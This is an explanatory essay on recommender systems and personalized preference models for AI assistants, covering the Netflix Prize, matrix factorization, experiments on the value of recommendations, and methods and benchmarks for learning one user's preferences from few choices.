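Matrix factorization became the standard method during the Netflix Prize. According to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012), the contest began on October 2, 2006, when Netflix released a set of film ratings and offered a million-dollar prize. The data held more than 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that 480,189 customers gave to 17,770 films. To win, a team had to predict unseen ratings with an error 10% below that of Netflix's own system. This took almost three years.

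Koren (2009), in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, describes part of the winning entry. It starts with a prediction that ignores personal taste. Suppose the average rating of all films is 3.7 stars, people rate *Titanic* 0.5 above that average, and a critical user named Joe tends to rate films 0.3 below it. The prediction for Joe and *Titanic* is then 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars. A full model adds a fourth term:

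predicted rating = overall mean + film effect + user effect + personal match

The personal match is the sum of the film's feature scores, each multiplied by the user's weight for that feature. If *Titanic* scores 1 on romance and 0.8 on spectacle, and Joe's weights are −0.5 and 0.25, the match is −0.3 and the prediction falls to 3.6.

Matrix factorization learns the features and weights from the ratings, so nobody has to supply them. The ratings form a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, and about 99% of its cells are empty. The method approximates this table with two much smaller ones, which list the features of each film and the weights of each user. The training program predicts each known rating and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. A penalty on large numbers keeps it from overfitting to a few ratings. Koren and Bell note in *Advances in Collaborative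 Filtering* that some of the learned features may be recognizable, such as comedy versus drama, while others have no obvious meaning. Some personalized reward models use the same construction.

### How much of a rating is personal

The contest measured error as the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. The share of the variance that a model explains is one minus the ratio of its squared error to the squared error from always predicting the overall mean. In the next table, the errors for the three simple averages come from Althoff's (2021) lecture slides at the University of Washington, and the rest come from Koren and Bell.

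| Prediction | Error in stars | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 1.1296 | 0% |
| Each user's average | 1.0651 | 11.1% |
| Each film's average | 1.0533 | 13.1% |
| Film and user effects together | 0.9799 | 24.7% |
| The same plus personal match, with 200 features | 0.9009 | 36.4% |
| The same plus changes over time and which films the user rated | 0.8799 | 39.3% |
| Level needed to win the prize | 0.8563 | 42.5% |

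Personal match adds about 12 percentage points to the variance explained by film and user effects. The figure depends somewhat on how good the impersonal part is. Koren's more elaborate version without personal match explained 32.5% of the variance, 10 points below the winning level. Much of his improvement came from counting how many films the user had rated that day. He suspects that people who rate many films at once are recalling old ones, and that some films tend to be remembered only by people who loved them and others only by people who hated them. The count would then carry some information about taste, and most of its benefit did disappear once the model included personal match.

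About half of the 25 points for film and user effects don't help with choosing a film, because the user effect, like Raj's corrections for how people use a rating scale, doesn't change the order of the films. Only the film effect and the personal match change the order, and they explain about 13% and 12% of the variance. By this measure, Joe's own taste matters about as much to what he should watch as the film's general reputation.

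The data probably understate how much tastes differ. People rate films they chose to watch, so someone who can't stand horror rarely rates any. Koren and Bell point out that the choice of films to rate is informative, and their predictions improved when they used it. Even at the winning level, more than half of the variance remains unexplained, and this must include both tastes that the models failed to learn and inconsistency in users' ratings. Ratings that a user gives on the same day tend to cluster around one value, perhaps because of mood or because someone else in the household is using the account. Allowing for these daily shifts reduced the error of the impersonal model from 0.9731 to 0.9605, about three times the improvement from allowing for gradual drift in how generously each user rates.

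### What personal recommendations add at Netflix

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) examines how recommendations affect people's choices, whereas the contest was about predicting ratings. It models the viewing of about two million American Netflix users over 35 days in early 2025, when roughly 7,000 titles were available. Five of the six researchers worked for Netflix and had a financial stake in it, and the sixth had been a paid contractor.

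Their model treats each day as one choice between all the titles and watching nothing. The value of title j to a user that day is

v(j) = her current tastes · features of j + a bonus if the homepage recommends j

and the probability that she watches it is

P(j) = e^v(j) / (1 + the sum of e^v(k) over all titles k)

where the 1 stands for watching nothing. This extends the Bradley-Terry rule from two options to thousands. The size of the bonus depends on the title and on how prominently the homepage shows it. The model doesn't store a set of tastes for each user. It computes them from the titles she has already watched, giving some more weight than others, so they can change as she watches more.

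Netflix recommends a title to people it expects to like it, so comparing users who saw the recommendation with users who didn't would attribute to the recommendation some viewing that came from tastes they already had. But Netflix also varies its recommendations partly at random to learn from the results, and Zielnicki and colleagues used this variation to estimate the bonus from the recommendation itself.

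The researchers then checked the model against a randomized experiment. For five weeks, Netflix showed some categories of title more often and others less often to eight groups of about a million users each. When a title appears less often, some would-be viewers switch to something else and others watch nothing. The researchers fitted the model to users outside these groups and used it to predict where the lost viewing would go. The predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with what happened.

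The researchers used the fitted model to simulate replacing Netflix's recommender with simpler ones. They measured engagement (the probability that a user watches anything on a given day) and how concentrated viewing was on a few titles (the sum of the titles' squared viewing shares).

| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −16% | −2.5% |
| Most popular | −12% | +42.5% |
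| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% |

If the current system's engagement is 100, random recommendations would give 84, popular ones 88 and matrix factorization 96. Random recommendations do fairly well because people can still search for what they want and continue a series they have started. Knowing what is popular adds 4 points to the random score, and knowing the individual user adds another 12, three times as much. Even so, a service with no information about individual users would keep 88% of their engagement.

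These figures are a model's predictions, made without switching off Netflix's real system. The experiment changed recommendations about as much as the company's routine tests do, so it supports the predictions for modest changes, but replacing the whole recommender would be a far larger change. Zielnicki and colleagues think the actual losses would probably be greater, because users would stop trusting poor recommendations. However, they compared the current system with a basic, untuned form of matrix factorization, so the 4% may overstate the current system's advantage over a carefully built version.

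Concentration figures matter more for people with unusual tastes. Matrix factorization recovers two thirds of the engagement lost by showing everyone the same popular titles, but it concentrates viewing almost as much. A simple personal model can raise average engagement considerably while still steering most people towards the same few things.

### Why titles of middling popularity gain most

When Netflix recommends a title to someone, she is much more likely to watch it than an average user who doesn't get the recommendation. Zielnicki and colleagues divide this difference into three parts. Selection is the part that would exist without the recommendation, because the system picks people who already like similar titles. Exposure is the effect that recommending the title would have on an average user. Targeting is the additional effect that the recommendation has on the people the system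 picked.

Averaged over recommended titles, selection accounts for 51.3% of the difference, targeting for 41.9% and exposure for 6.8%. Recommending a title to an average user still roughly triples their chance of watching it. If an average user has one chance in 1,000 of watching the title unprompted, the three shares imply about the following chances per 1,000.

| User | Without recommendation | With recommendation |
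|---|---|---|
| Average user | 1 | 3 |
| User picked by the system | 16 | 30 |

The total difference is 29, from 1 to 30. Selection accounts for 15 of it (from 1 to 16) and exposure for 2 (from 1 to 3). The recommendation raises the chosen user's chance by 14, of which 2 is the ordinary exposure effect and 12 is due to targeting.

Chosen users watched what the system recommended 30 times in 1,000, but 16 of those would have happened without the recommendation. A developer who counted only how often they watched might credit the system with all 30. An assistant's suggestions can similarly look successful when they only anticipate what the principal was about to do.

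The size of the targeting share depends on the model's assumption that a recommendation in a given position raises a given title's appeal by the same amount for every user. In the model, the chosen users respond more only because they were already closer to watching the title, so the same increase changes their decision more often. Some people may follow recommendations much more readily than others with the same tastes, but the model leaves this out.

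Targeted recommendations help moderately popular titles most. A hit appeals to nearly everyone, so it matters little which users see it recommended. A moderately popular title appeals to a large but specific group, many of whom might never find it on their own. Niche titles gain less, and Zielnicki and colleagues suggest that they may be too niche to target well. This is evidence against the popular expectation that personal recommendations would mainly benefit obscure works. It is also discouraging for users with unusual tastes, since a system that learns from other people's choices has the least relevant data when few people choose as they do.

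### Experiments with film and news recommendations

Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, ran a randomized experiment on MovieLens, a noncommercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them. For each user, they took the 750 films the site rated most suitable and randomly divided them into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. For films in the second, the researchers only asked the user how good she expected them to be, which made her aware of the films without recommending them. They did neither for the third group.

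In a six-month study of more than 1,000 users, people watched 1.2% of the films in the third group. Being asked about a film raised that figure by 0.2 percentage points, while a recommendation raised it by 1.8 points, so reminding people that a film exists explains little of the recommendation's effect. When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expectations closer to the site's prediction. They also looked up more information about recommended films.

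All three groups consisted of films chosen to suit the user, so the experiment measures the effect of recommending a film, not the gain over a popular list. But it complicates the use of choices as evidence of preferences. If an assistant suggests a hotel and the user takes it, she may have preferred it all along, or the suggestion may have persuaded her that it was good. A personal model that records every accepted suggestion as her preference will partly learn from its own suggestions.

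A test at the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten* comes closer to measuring the gain from personalization. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which split some 56,000 subscribers into two halves. One half saw articles ranked by popularity, recency and past click rates. For the other half, those measures made up 80% of the ranking, and a matrix factorization score for personal taste made up the other 20%. Editors kept control of the top positions for both groups.

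| | Readers | Clicks | Articles seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ranking | about 28,000 | about 336,000 | about 641,000 |
| 20% personal ranking | about 28,000 | about 339,000 | about 563,000 |

Readers with the personalized version clicked on 60% of the articles they saw, compared with 52% for the others. But they opened only about 1% more articles, and nearly all of the improvement came from them scrolling past fewer articles they didn't want. They also spent longer on the articles they opened, and as a group they read a wider range. The test ran for about a month, and unlike the Netflix figures, these come from people's actual use of both versions.

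Earlier news experiments, which Holzleitner and colleagues review, found larger gains over popularity. Personalized lists at Google News received 38% more clicks than lists of recently popular stories, although the popularity lists occasionally did better for celebrity news. At *Forbes*, the best of 20 methods beat a popularity list by 37%, but its developers reported that beating popularity at all had been difficult. A later version at Google News raised clicks on recommended stories by 30% over the previous personalized method but did not raise total clicks on the page, so readers apparently clicked less elsewhere on it. They did visit the site 14% more often. An assistant's developer could similarly overestimate the benefit of a personalized feature by counting how often people use it without checking what they stopped using.

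### What a recommender does with a new user

A recommender has no history for a new user, so most systems fall back on what is popular. Matrix factorization does this without a special rule. Koren estimates how generously a user rates by taking her average deviation from the expected ratings and shrinking it towards zero, in effect setting the ratio of noise to real differences between people at 10. If a new user rates every film one star below expectation, the estimate is only −0.17 after two ratings, −0.5 after ten, and −0.95 after 208, the average number of ratings per user in the contest data. The penalty on large numbers similarly keeps her taste weights close to zero until she has supplied enough ratings to move them. Before her first rating, both personal terms are zero, so the model ranks films for her by their average rating.

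Showing popular films to a new user is sensible, but it can prolong the cold start for someone with unusual tastes. If the first screen contains only popular films, she can reveal only which of them she dislikes least, and her choice then looks like mild agreement with the majority. Netflix's random variation reduces this problem by occasionally showing people titles that the system wouldn't otherwise pick for them.

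New items have a cold start too. At *Aftenposten*, the personal score was trained only on subscribers' behaviour and on articles with at least 100 clicks in the previous 21 days. The analysis excluded anyone who had subscribed for less than two months, so its results don't apply to new readers.

Recommender systems can use descriptions of titles when viewing history is missing. Zielnicki and colleagues built a second version of their model that described each title by its cast, genre and human-written tags, so that it could estimate demand for titles nobody had yet watched. This version explained 65% of the variation in where viewing went during the experiment, compared with 73% for the version that learned features from viewing alone. The version with descriptions did better when the researchers used data from less than about 30% of the two million users.

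### What carries over to an assistant

These results come from services that suggest things to watch or read, and several differences limit what they imply for an assistant. Engagement can diverge from benefit to the user. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to say how much people benefit from watching more. At *Aftenposten*, the personalized version apparently saved readers some scrolling, but a developer who wanted people to see as many articles as possible would have counted it a failure. The mismatch can be worse for an assistant, because one that books the right train after a single message gets less use than one that needs six. Its developer should ask whether the principal got what she wanted, and count the time it took against the assistant.

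A recommender can also be useful when most of its suggestions are wrong. Netflix's homepage offers dozens of titles, and a user who likes one of them can ignore the rest. The retired teacher's assistant has to book one journey. A list of popular options might include a night train near the bottom, but an assistant that picks the most popular option will book a flight. The 12% loss at Netflix is therefore a poor estimate of what an assistant loses without a personal model. The loss could be much larger on tasks where people want different things and the assistant acts on one answer.

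Matrix factorization relies on many people having rated the same items. A letter that an assistant writes for one person has no earlier readers, so the assistant has to judge it by features such as length or bluntness. Netflix's model based on descriptions suggests that this can work reasonably well when the features are good. An assistant can also write a blunt letter that nobody else has ever asked for, whereas a recommender can't offer a niche film that is missing from its catalogue.

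The comparison with popularity still applies despite all these differences. A developer should test a personalized assistant against the best version that treats everyone alike, because outperforming a random or careless version shows little about the value of knowing the individual. It's also worth occasionally withholding a personalized suggestion when the stakes are low, to see what the principal would choose without it.

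An assistant's largest advantage over a recommender is that people can tell it what they want. If the teacher says "no flights", her assistant can follow that from the first day, without finding other people who dislike flying. But when she doesn't think to mention a preference, the assistant has to learn it from her choices, as a recommender does, and it will usually have far fewer choices to learn from. The average customer in the Netflix contest had rated 208 films, while she may take four long journeys a year.

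## Building a model of one person's preferences

A developer can build a personal model even when a user has made very few choices. The methods differ in how much data they need and whether that data comes only from the user or also from other people.

| Method | From the user | From other people | Personal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction | One sentence | Nothing | The user's own words |
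| Memory | Ordinary conversations | Nothing | Notes written by the assistant |
| Inferred profile | About 5 to 15 choices | Optional examples for tuning | A written description |
| Fitted weights | About 10 to 20 comparisons | Thousands of comparisons, labelled by person | A short list of numbers |

### Standing instructions

A standing instruction is something the user writes once, such as "no flights". The assistant's software adds it to every new conversation, so the language model reads it before the request. Even an unusual preference therefore takes effect on the first day.

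But the user has to know what she wants and put it into words. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) point out that the average user struggles to write instructions for a language model and may be unaware of some of her own preferences. The retired teacher would think to mention flights, but she might not notice that she dislikes apologies until she reads one in a draft. An instruction can also cover more than its author intended. If she writes only "No flights", the assistant can't tell whether that still applies if her sister falls ill in Iceland. Adding that her reason is the climate and that emergencies are an exception would help it decide.

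Prohibitions may be harder for models to apply than positive requests. *Textual User Taste* (Damianou, 2026) describes the written taste profiles that Spotify generates for millions of listeners. Positive requests steered the profiles successfully, but the system had difficulty with negation and with short-term changes in taste. This result may not carry over from music to travel, but the teacher could still try writing "take trains or ferries" alongside "no flights".

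The assistant must also keep following the instruction as a conversation gets longer. To test this, Zhao, Hong and colleagues built PrefEval, a set of 3,000 preferences paired with requests across 20 topics. The test places both explicit and implied preferences in long conversations. A developer can run a similar test by stating a preference, adding fifty unrelated messages and then making a request whose typical answer would violate the preference. To test "no flights", for example, the developer would ask about a journey that people usually make by plane.

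### Notes the assistant writes for itself

An assistant with memory can record preferences the user never thought to write down. During a conversation, ChatGPT's language model picks out details that may be useful later and calls a tool to save each one as a short note. In later conversations, an assistant's software can give the model all the notes or search for the ones that seem relevant.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 such notes from ChatGPT users in the United States and Europe. Eighty regular users had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it, and 65 of them had notes. Only 84 notes (4%) followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96% without a detected request. The researchers looked for words such as "remember", "store" and "save", so they would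 have missed requests such as "from now on, keep it short". The true share of unrequested notes is therefore probably somewhat lower than 96%.

The researchers judged that 84% of the notes were directly grounded in what the user had said, which leaves about 330 that were not. A grounded note can still be misleading. If the teacher asks about flights to Oslo for her nephew, "User is planning a flight to Oslo" is close to what she said but wrongly suggests that she is travelling. About half of the notes contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions, and 35% of participants had notes containing health information. OpenAI's policy is not to store sensitive information unless the user asks. These categories are approximate because the researchers used GPT-4o to assign them, and on personal data it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time.

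Retrieving the right note is a separate problem. Shi (2026) observes in *Weaver* that evidence of a preference is scattered across conversations and tied to the situation in which the user expressed it, so systems easily confuse preferences that apply under different conditions. The teacher may want blunt letters to her bank and gentle ones to a bereaved friend, and a search for notes about letters will find both. Shi's method starts with what the assistant needs to know for the current request, uses each conversation it finds to look for missing information, and then works out which preferences apply.

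A correct note can also do harm when the assistant applies it too widely. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tests whether a stored preference for short answers leads models to leave out information the user needs for a decision. Google's Gemini omitted such information 16% of the time at baseline and 64% of the time with the preference in memory. A long memory without the preference raised the figure to 40%, and adding the preference to the long memory raised it to 63%. Notes about who the user was, such as her having left school at 15, had little effect. So a developer should test whether the assistant's answers are short and still include what matters, such as the deadline for cancelling a ticket.

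### A profile inferred from past choices

Choices can reveal preferences that a user never mentions, but each choice has many possible explanations. If a teacher picks the shorter of two letters, she may prefer short letters, or she may have disliked an apology in the longer one. SynthesizeMe, a method from Ryan and colleagues, has a language model propose explanations and keeps those that help predict the same person's other choices.

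1. **Guess.** The model sees a request and two responses, without any information about the user. It predicts which response she chose and explains why. The program discards explanations that came with a wrong prediction.
2. **Check.** The program repeats this with ten random subsets of her choices. It tests how well each resulting set of explanations helps the model predict choices it has set aside, and keeps the best set.
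3. **Summarize.** The model turns the surviving explanations into a short description of the user. The program then uses this description to select her most informative past choices, again keeping the best of ten attempts.

The description and the selected choices go into the prompt of a model that judges new responses for her. She can read the description, and a developer can give it to a different model.

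The check is weak when a user has made few choices. Suppose the program sets aside three choices and all ten sets of explanations predict them at random. The chance that at least one set predicts all three correctly is still 74%. With five choices, it falls to 27%. The typical user from Chatbot Arena, one of Ryan and colleagues' two data sources, had only seven comparisons in total, so a description of such a user may seem convincing largely by luck.

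*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information a written profile preserves. One language model read some of a person's ratings and described the values that seemed to explain them. The researchers trained a second model to predict the person's other ratings from that description. They compared its prediction error with the errors of models that had the original ratings or no information about the person. If, hypothetically, the original ratings reduce the error from 1.00 to 0.80 and the profile reduces it to 0.86, the profile preserves 0.14/0.20, or 70%, of the usable information. On four large datasets, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro preserved more than 70%.

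Age, sex and other demographic details usually gave the second model much less information than the profiles did. The exception was a survey of political opinions, where party affiliation was highly informative. Since the original ratings remained the best source, a developer should keep the user's choices even after summarizing them, so that a better model can later write a new profile.

A user's own explanations are especially valuable. Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues, in *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, gave GPT-5 descriptions of books and other products along with a user's past reviews. Without training on the task, it recommended items about as well as matrix factorization trained on around a million choices by many users. A complaint that a novel was too slow applies to many other novels, whereas a purchase records only one decision. If the teacher crosses out an apology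 and adds "I'm not sorry, they owe me the money", her assistant learns more than from the deletion alone.

Written profiles may serve people with unusual tastes less well than their detail suggests. *When LLM-Inferred User Context Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (Agah, 2026) compared profiles written by a language model with numerical summaries of the same viewing histories. The numerical summaries worked better for the roughly 80% of users with habitual tastes, and the written profiles for those who were exploring. But the written profiles also shifted recommendations towards popular titles, which reduced novelty and left much more of the catalogue unused. One possible reason is that a model given the description "enjoys slow travel" predicts what the typical person who enjoys slow travel would like, which brings back part of the population prior.

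### Fitting a few numbers to each person

The methods that need the most data describe a person by her weights on a small number of shared rewards, much as matrix factorization describes a Netflix customer. Developers call such a model low-rank because a few numbers per person generate a full table of preferences. With two shared rewards, 1,000 users and 1,000 letters, the model uses 4,000 numbers, two for each user and two for each letter, to predict a million rewards.

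In this invented example, the shared rewards are brevity and warmth. The teacher has a weight of 1 on brevity and −1 on warmth, and her neighbour has the opposite weights.

| Letter | Brevity | Warmth | Teacher's reward | Neighbour's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and blunt | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Short and warm | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Long and blunt | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Long and warm | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

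Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the teacher chooses the short, blunt letter over the short, warm one 88% of the time, and over the long, warm one 98% of the time. Her neighbour ranks the four letters in the reverse order. Their weights average zero on both rewards, so a model that used the averages would rate all four letters equally.

The example also shows why methods that allow only non-negative weights adding up to one can't represent the teacher's dislike of warmth. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, build this rule into their own method and describe LoRe, an earlier one, in the same way. Let w be the teacher's weight on brevity, so that her weight on warmth is 1 − w. The model then gives

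short and blunt: w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1

short and warm: w + (1 − w) = 1

No value of w between 0 and 1 puts the blunt letter ahead. The best fit is w = 1, which gives the two letters equal scores and predicts her choice no better than a coin toss. More generally, no combination of non-negative weights can rank a response above another that scores at least as high on every shared reward.

A separate reward for bluntness would help, but these methods learn the shared rewards from data and are unlikely to learn that one if few people in the data like blunt letters. Even if negative weights are allowed, no set of weights can represent a preference about something that none of the shared rewards measures, such as whether a journey is by night.

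### Estimating the weights of a new user

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, allow weights of either sign. Their method, PReF, first learns the shared rewards from comparisons labelled by person. It then holds those rewards fixed and estimates a new user's weights from 10 to 20 comparisons, choosing each question to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible. If d is the list of differences between two responses on the shared rewards, and p is the predicted probability that she picks the first, then

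information so far: H = βI + the sum of p(1 − p)·d·dᵀ over past questions

uncertainty about a new pair: √(dᵀH⁻¹d), up to a constant

where I is the identity matrix and β is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Suppose β is 1 and the teacher has already compared four pairs of letters that were equally warm but two points apart on brevity. If each was close to a 50–50 choice, it added 0.25 × 2² = 1 to the information about brevity. The total is now 5 for brevity and still 1 for warmth. The uncertainty is 0.89 for another pair two points apart on brevity, and 2 for a pair two points apart on warmth, so the next question should be about warmth.

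The penalty pulls a new user's weights towards zero, where the model predicts a 50% chance that the user prefers either option in a pair. This represents no preference rather than the typical preference. A developer who wants to keep the population prior during the cold start can shrink the weights towards the shared direction instead.

Variational preference learning uses a neural network instead of explicit weights. The network takes several of the user's comparisons and produces a probability distribution over a short list of numbers that describes her. The reward model uses these numbers as an extra input when it scores a response. This can capture more complicated tastes than a weighted sum, but Lee and colleagues report that the method can fail when each user supplies little feedback. The network then produces nearly the same distribution for everyone, so the reward model no longer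 adapts to the individual user.

Another method, PAL, learns a few prototypes, each representing a typical set of tastes. It describes a user's ideal point as a mixture of these prototypes and ranks responses by how close they are to that point. If the mixture weights can't be negative and must add up to one, the point always lies between the prototypes. Suppose one prototype represents people who accept one extra hour of travel to avoid a flight, and the other represents people who accept six. No mixture of the two will describe the teacher, who accepts fourteen.

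Lee and colleagues combine prototypes with a measure of uncertainty. Their method gives more influence to comparisons with more certain estimates, then weights the prototypes by how closely they match the user. When the matching prototypes disagree about a response, the method makes a less confident prediction. For example, suppose a prototype with weight 0.75 favours response A by three points and one with weight 0.25 favours B by one point. The weighted average favours A by two points, which would normally mean an 88% chance that the user picks A. The method lowers this to 79% because the prototypes disagree. An assistant could use such a drop as a reason to ask the user.

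Users can't easily correct a list of numbers, so *From Weights to Words* (2026) translates fitted weights into statements that people can read and edit. If the teacher saw "You like short letters" and knew that her real objection was to apologies, she could fix an error that might otherwise take many comparisons to find.

### Learning the wrong lesson from consistent choices

A personal model can fit all of someone's past choices and still be wrong about the next one. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain treatments. These doctors all happen to work in family medicine. An assistant that learns "prefers family medicine" will steer her away from a specialist who explains things well.

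To test for this, the researchers invented users whose choices always combined an underlying value with a surface feature. One user might consistently prefer an AI agent that avoids harm and speaks formally to one that promotes justice and speaks informally. After seeing 5, 20 or 40 of these choices, each model had to predict whether the user would choose an informal agent that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice. The nine models chose the option that matched the value only 30% of the time on average. All nine scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and the larger models did slightly worse than the smaller ones. Explicitly telling the models to follow the value raised their scores, but they stayed below 50%.

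Both explanations fit the examples equally well, and the researchers decided in advance to count following the value as correct, so the 30% isn't an ordinary accuracy score. People sometimes do care more about the surface feature, as the teacher does when she chooses her letters for their bluntness. The result is still worrying because all nine models leaned the same way on choices in healthcare, finance and law, where confusing a habit with a reason can be harmful.

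The value and the feature always occur together, so the assistant needs a choice that separates them rather than more examples of the same kind. It could ask the patient whether she would rather see a specialist who explains everything or a family doctor who rushes. For the teacher, it could offer a comfortable day train, which would help show whether she likes travelling by night or just avoids flying.

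### Keeping the model up to date

Most preferences last, but an assistant needs a way to notice when one doesn't. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) follows 1,554 cases in which a user engaged with a category of content over time. The user kept returning to the category in 77% of cases, and the interest faded in 13%. The paper recommends that an assistant's memory of a preference include how recent the evidence for it is, any evidence against it, and when the preference should stop applying.

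The simplest approach is to let old evidence lose weight with time, but this can erase the preferences of people who act on them rarely. Suppose every observation loses half its weight in six months and the teacher makes four long journeys a year. Just after a journey, the combined weight of all her trips is at most

1 + 0.71 + 0.50 + 0.35 + … = 3.4

however many years she has used the assistant. In the earlier example, where the noise variance was four times the variance between people, her own data would get a weight of 3.4/(3.4 + 4), or 0.46. The assistant's estimate of how much longer a journey she accepts would level off at about seven and a half extra hours. The night train takes eleven hours longer than flying, so the assistant would recommend flights indefinitely. To avoid this, the half-life would have to be about two years or more. It would be better to reduce the weight when she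 passes up a night train that was available than to reduce it every month.

Sometimes a user says something that casts doubt on a preference without clearly changing it. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, describe a user who says she likes savoury food, later mentions exploring local bakeries, and finally says she has come to enjoy something sweet. Her preference is first established, then uncertain, then revised. The researchers showed people 500 dialogues in five languages and asked which kind of reply they preferred at each stage. They then had eight models write their own replies and, in a separate test, choose among four, two of which were acceptable.

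| State of the preference | Replies people preferred | Models wrote an acceptable reply | Models picked an acceptable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | Act on it (90%) | 83% | 90% |
| Uncertain | Check it (28%), ask for more information (27%) or offer alternatives (27%) | 37% | 82% |
| Revised | Change course (26%), check (25%), offer alternatives (23%) or ask (20%) | 48% | 84% |

People chose an acceptable reply 92% of the time, and the models did nearly as well. When writing their own replies, however, the models followed the old preference in 52% of cases where newer evidence had replaced it. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, which newer models have since surpassed.

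The models had difficulty deciding which kind of reply to give. When the researchers specified the kind, the models gave it 95% of the time. A developer might therefore make that decision a separate step, although asking models to reason about the state of the preference before replying did not reliably help. Training the models to match people's choices worked better.

An assistant sometimes gives an outdated answer even after the user has explicitly changed a preference. *When Context Changes* (2026) uses dialogues in which a user changes one preference and then several others before asking about the first. In 600 dialogues where the old value had last appeared long before the question, the assistant's answer was current in 396 and out of date in 82. The dialogues were designed to be confusing, so the error rate in ordinary use may be lower.

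Models seem to have much more trouble recognizing a change in preference when an event implies it than when the user states it. Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), an article written by an AI, describes a study of nine models with 27,720 test items. The models were almost perfect when a user said her preference had changed. When an event implied the change, they recognized it only 2.2% to 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.3% for people. More computing time did not solve the problem. Some models worked out what the event meant for the user but were no more likely to act on it. The article doesn't name the models or include any test items, so its figures should be treated with some caution.

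The low scores also depended heavily on how the researchers presented the task. When they framed it as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation, accuracy rose by 52 percentage points, but the models started overriding preferences users had explicitly stated. If the teacher mentions that she is having a hip replaced, for example, an assistant that ignores the news may book her an upper berth, while one that reads too much into it may replace her night train with a flight. A better assistant would keep the night train and ask whether she needs a lower berth.

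## Testing whether a personal model predicts preferences better

To measure what a personal model adds, a developer holds out some of a user's comparisons, fits the model to the rest, and counts how often it correctly predicts the user's choice in the held-out pairs. The developer also trains a shared model on the same data without the labels that identify users and scores it on the same pairs. The difference between the two scores estimates the gain from personalization.

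Testing on one person's choices gives a very rough estimate. Suppose the retired teacher has compared 60 pairs of letters and the developer holds out 20 of those comparisons. The shared model predicts 13 of them correctly and the personal model 15. Each score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the two extra correct predictions are weak evidence that the personal model is better. Developers therefore pool the held-out choices of many users.

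People's inconsistency also limits how high a model can score. In the study of answers based on people's own memories, participants made the same choice 68% of the time when asked again. If everyone is equally consistent, this means each person picks their preferred response 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). A model that always predicted the preferred response would then be right 80% of the time, and a much higher score would suggest a mistake in the test.

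### The PRISM dataset

The test needs many choices from the same identifiable people, and few public datasets have them. Researchers most often use PRISM (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*), which was collected from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first described in their own words how an AI should behave. Each then had about six conversations with chatbots: two on any subject, two related to their values, and two on something controversial where they live.

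The participant wrote the opening request and rated responses from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100. The best-rated model continued the conversation and offered two responses at each later turn. The study collected 68,371 rated responses from 21 models. According to *PEARL* (2026), PRISM is still the only public dataset that combines a preference survey with each user's numeric ratings of several responses to the same request.

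Some features of PRISM make personal taste hard to detect. The researchers told the models to stay within 50 words, which removes most differences in length and detail. Those differences were the most common source of disagreement in the annotator data discussed earlier. After the opening turn, both responses come from the same model, and Kirk and colleagues found that these later responses are more alike and get closer scores.

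Participants also wrote their own requests, so different people rarely judged the same pair of responses. A request can reveal something about its writer. If people who ask about prayer tend to prefer religious answers, a shared model can learn to favour such answers for those requests without knowing who is asking. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training on pooled preferences may pick up such patterns. A personal model's advantage over a shared model on PRISM reflects only what the personal model adds to the clues in the request.

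### Gains with simulated users and constructed answers

PReF estimates a new user's weights from 10 to 20 well-chosen comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues report that, with fewer than ten answers from a new user, it scored 10% to 15% higher than a shared reward model on AUC, a standard measure of how well predictions separate the two possible choices. They also found that 15 carefully chosen comparisons were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

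However, language models supplied the choices in these tests. PReF needs many people's judgments of the same pairs, which PRISM doesn't have, so language models simulated the participants and produced 50 judgments per request. The other dataset had 84 invented users, each assigned two traits, such as a liking for long answers. The results show that PReF quickly finds simple, stable preferences when they exist, but not how often real people have such preferences.

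Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. PReF estimated each volunteer's tastes from the first 15 comparisons. In the other 15, volunteers chose between GPT-4o's ordinary response and a version adapted to those estimated tastes. They chose the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). However, the adaptation may have made the answers better for everybody. The researchers could have checked this by including answers adapted for a different volunteer.

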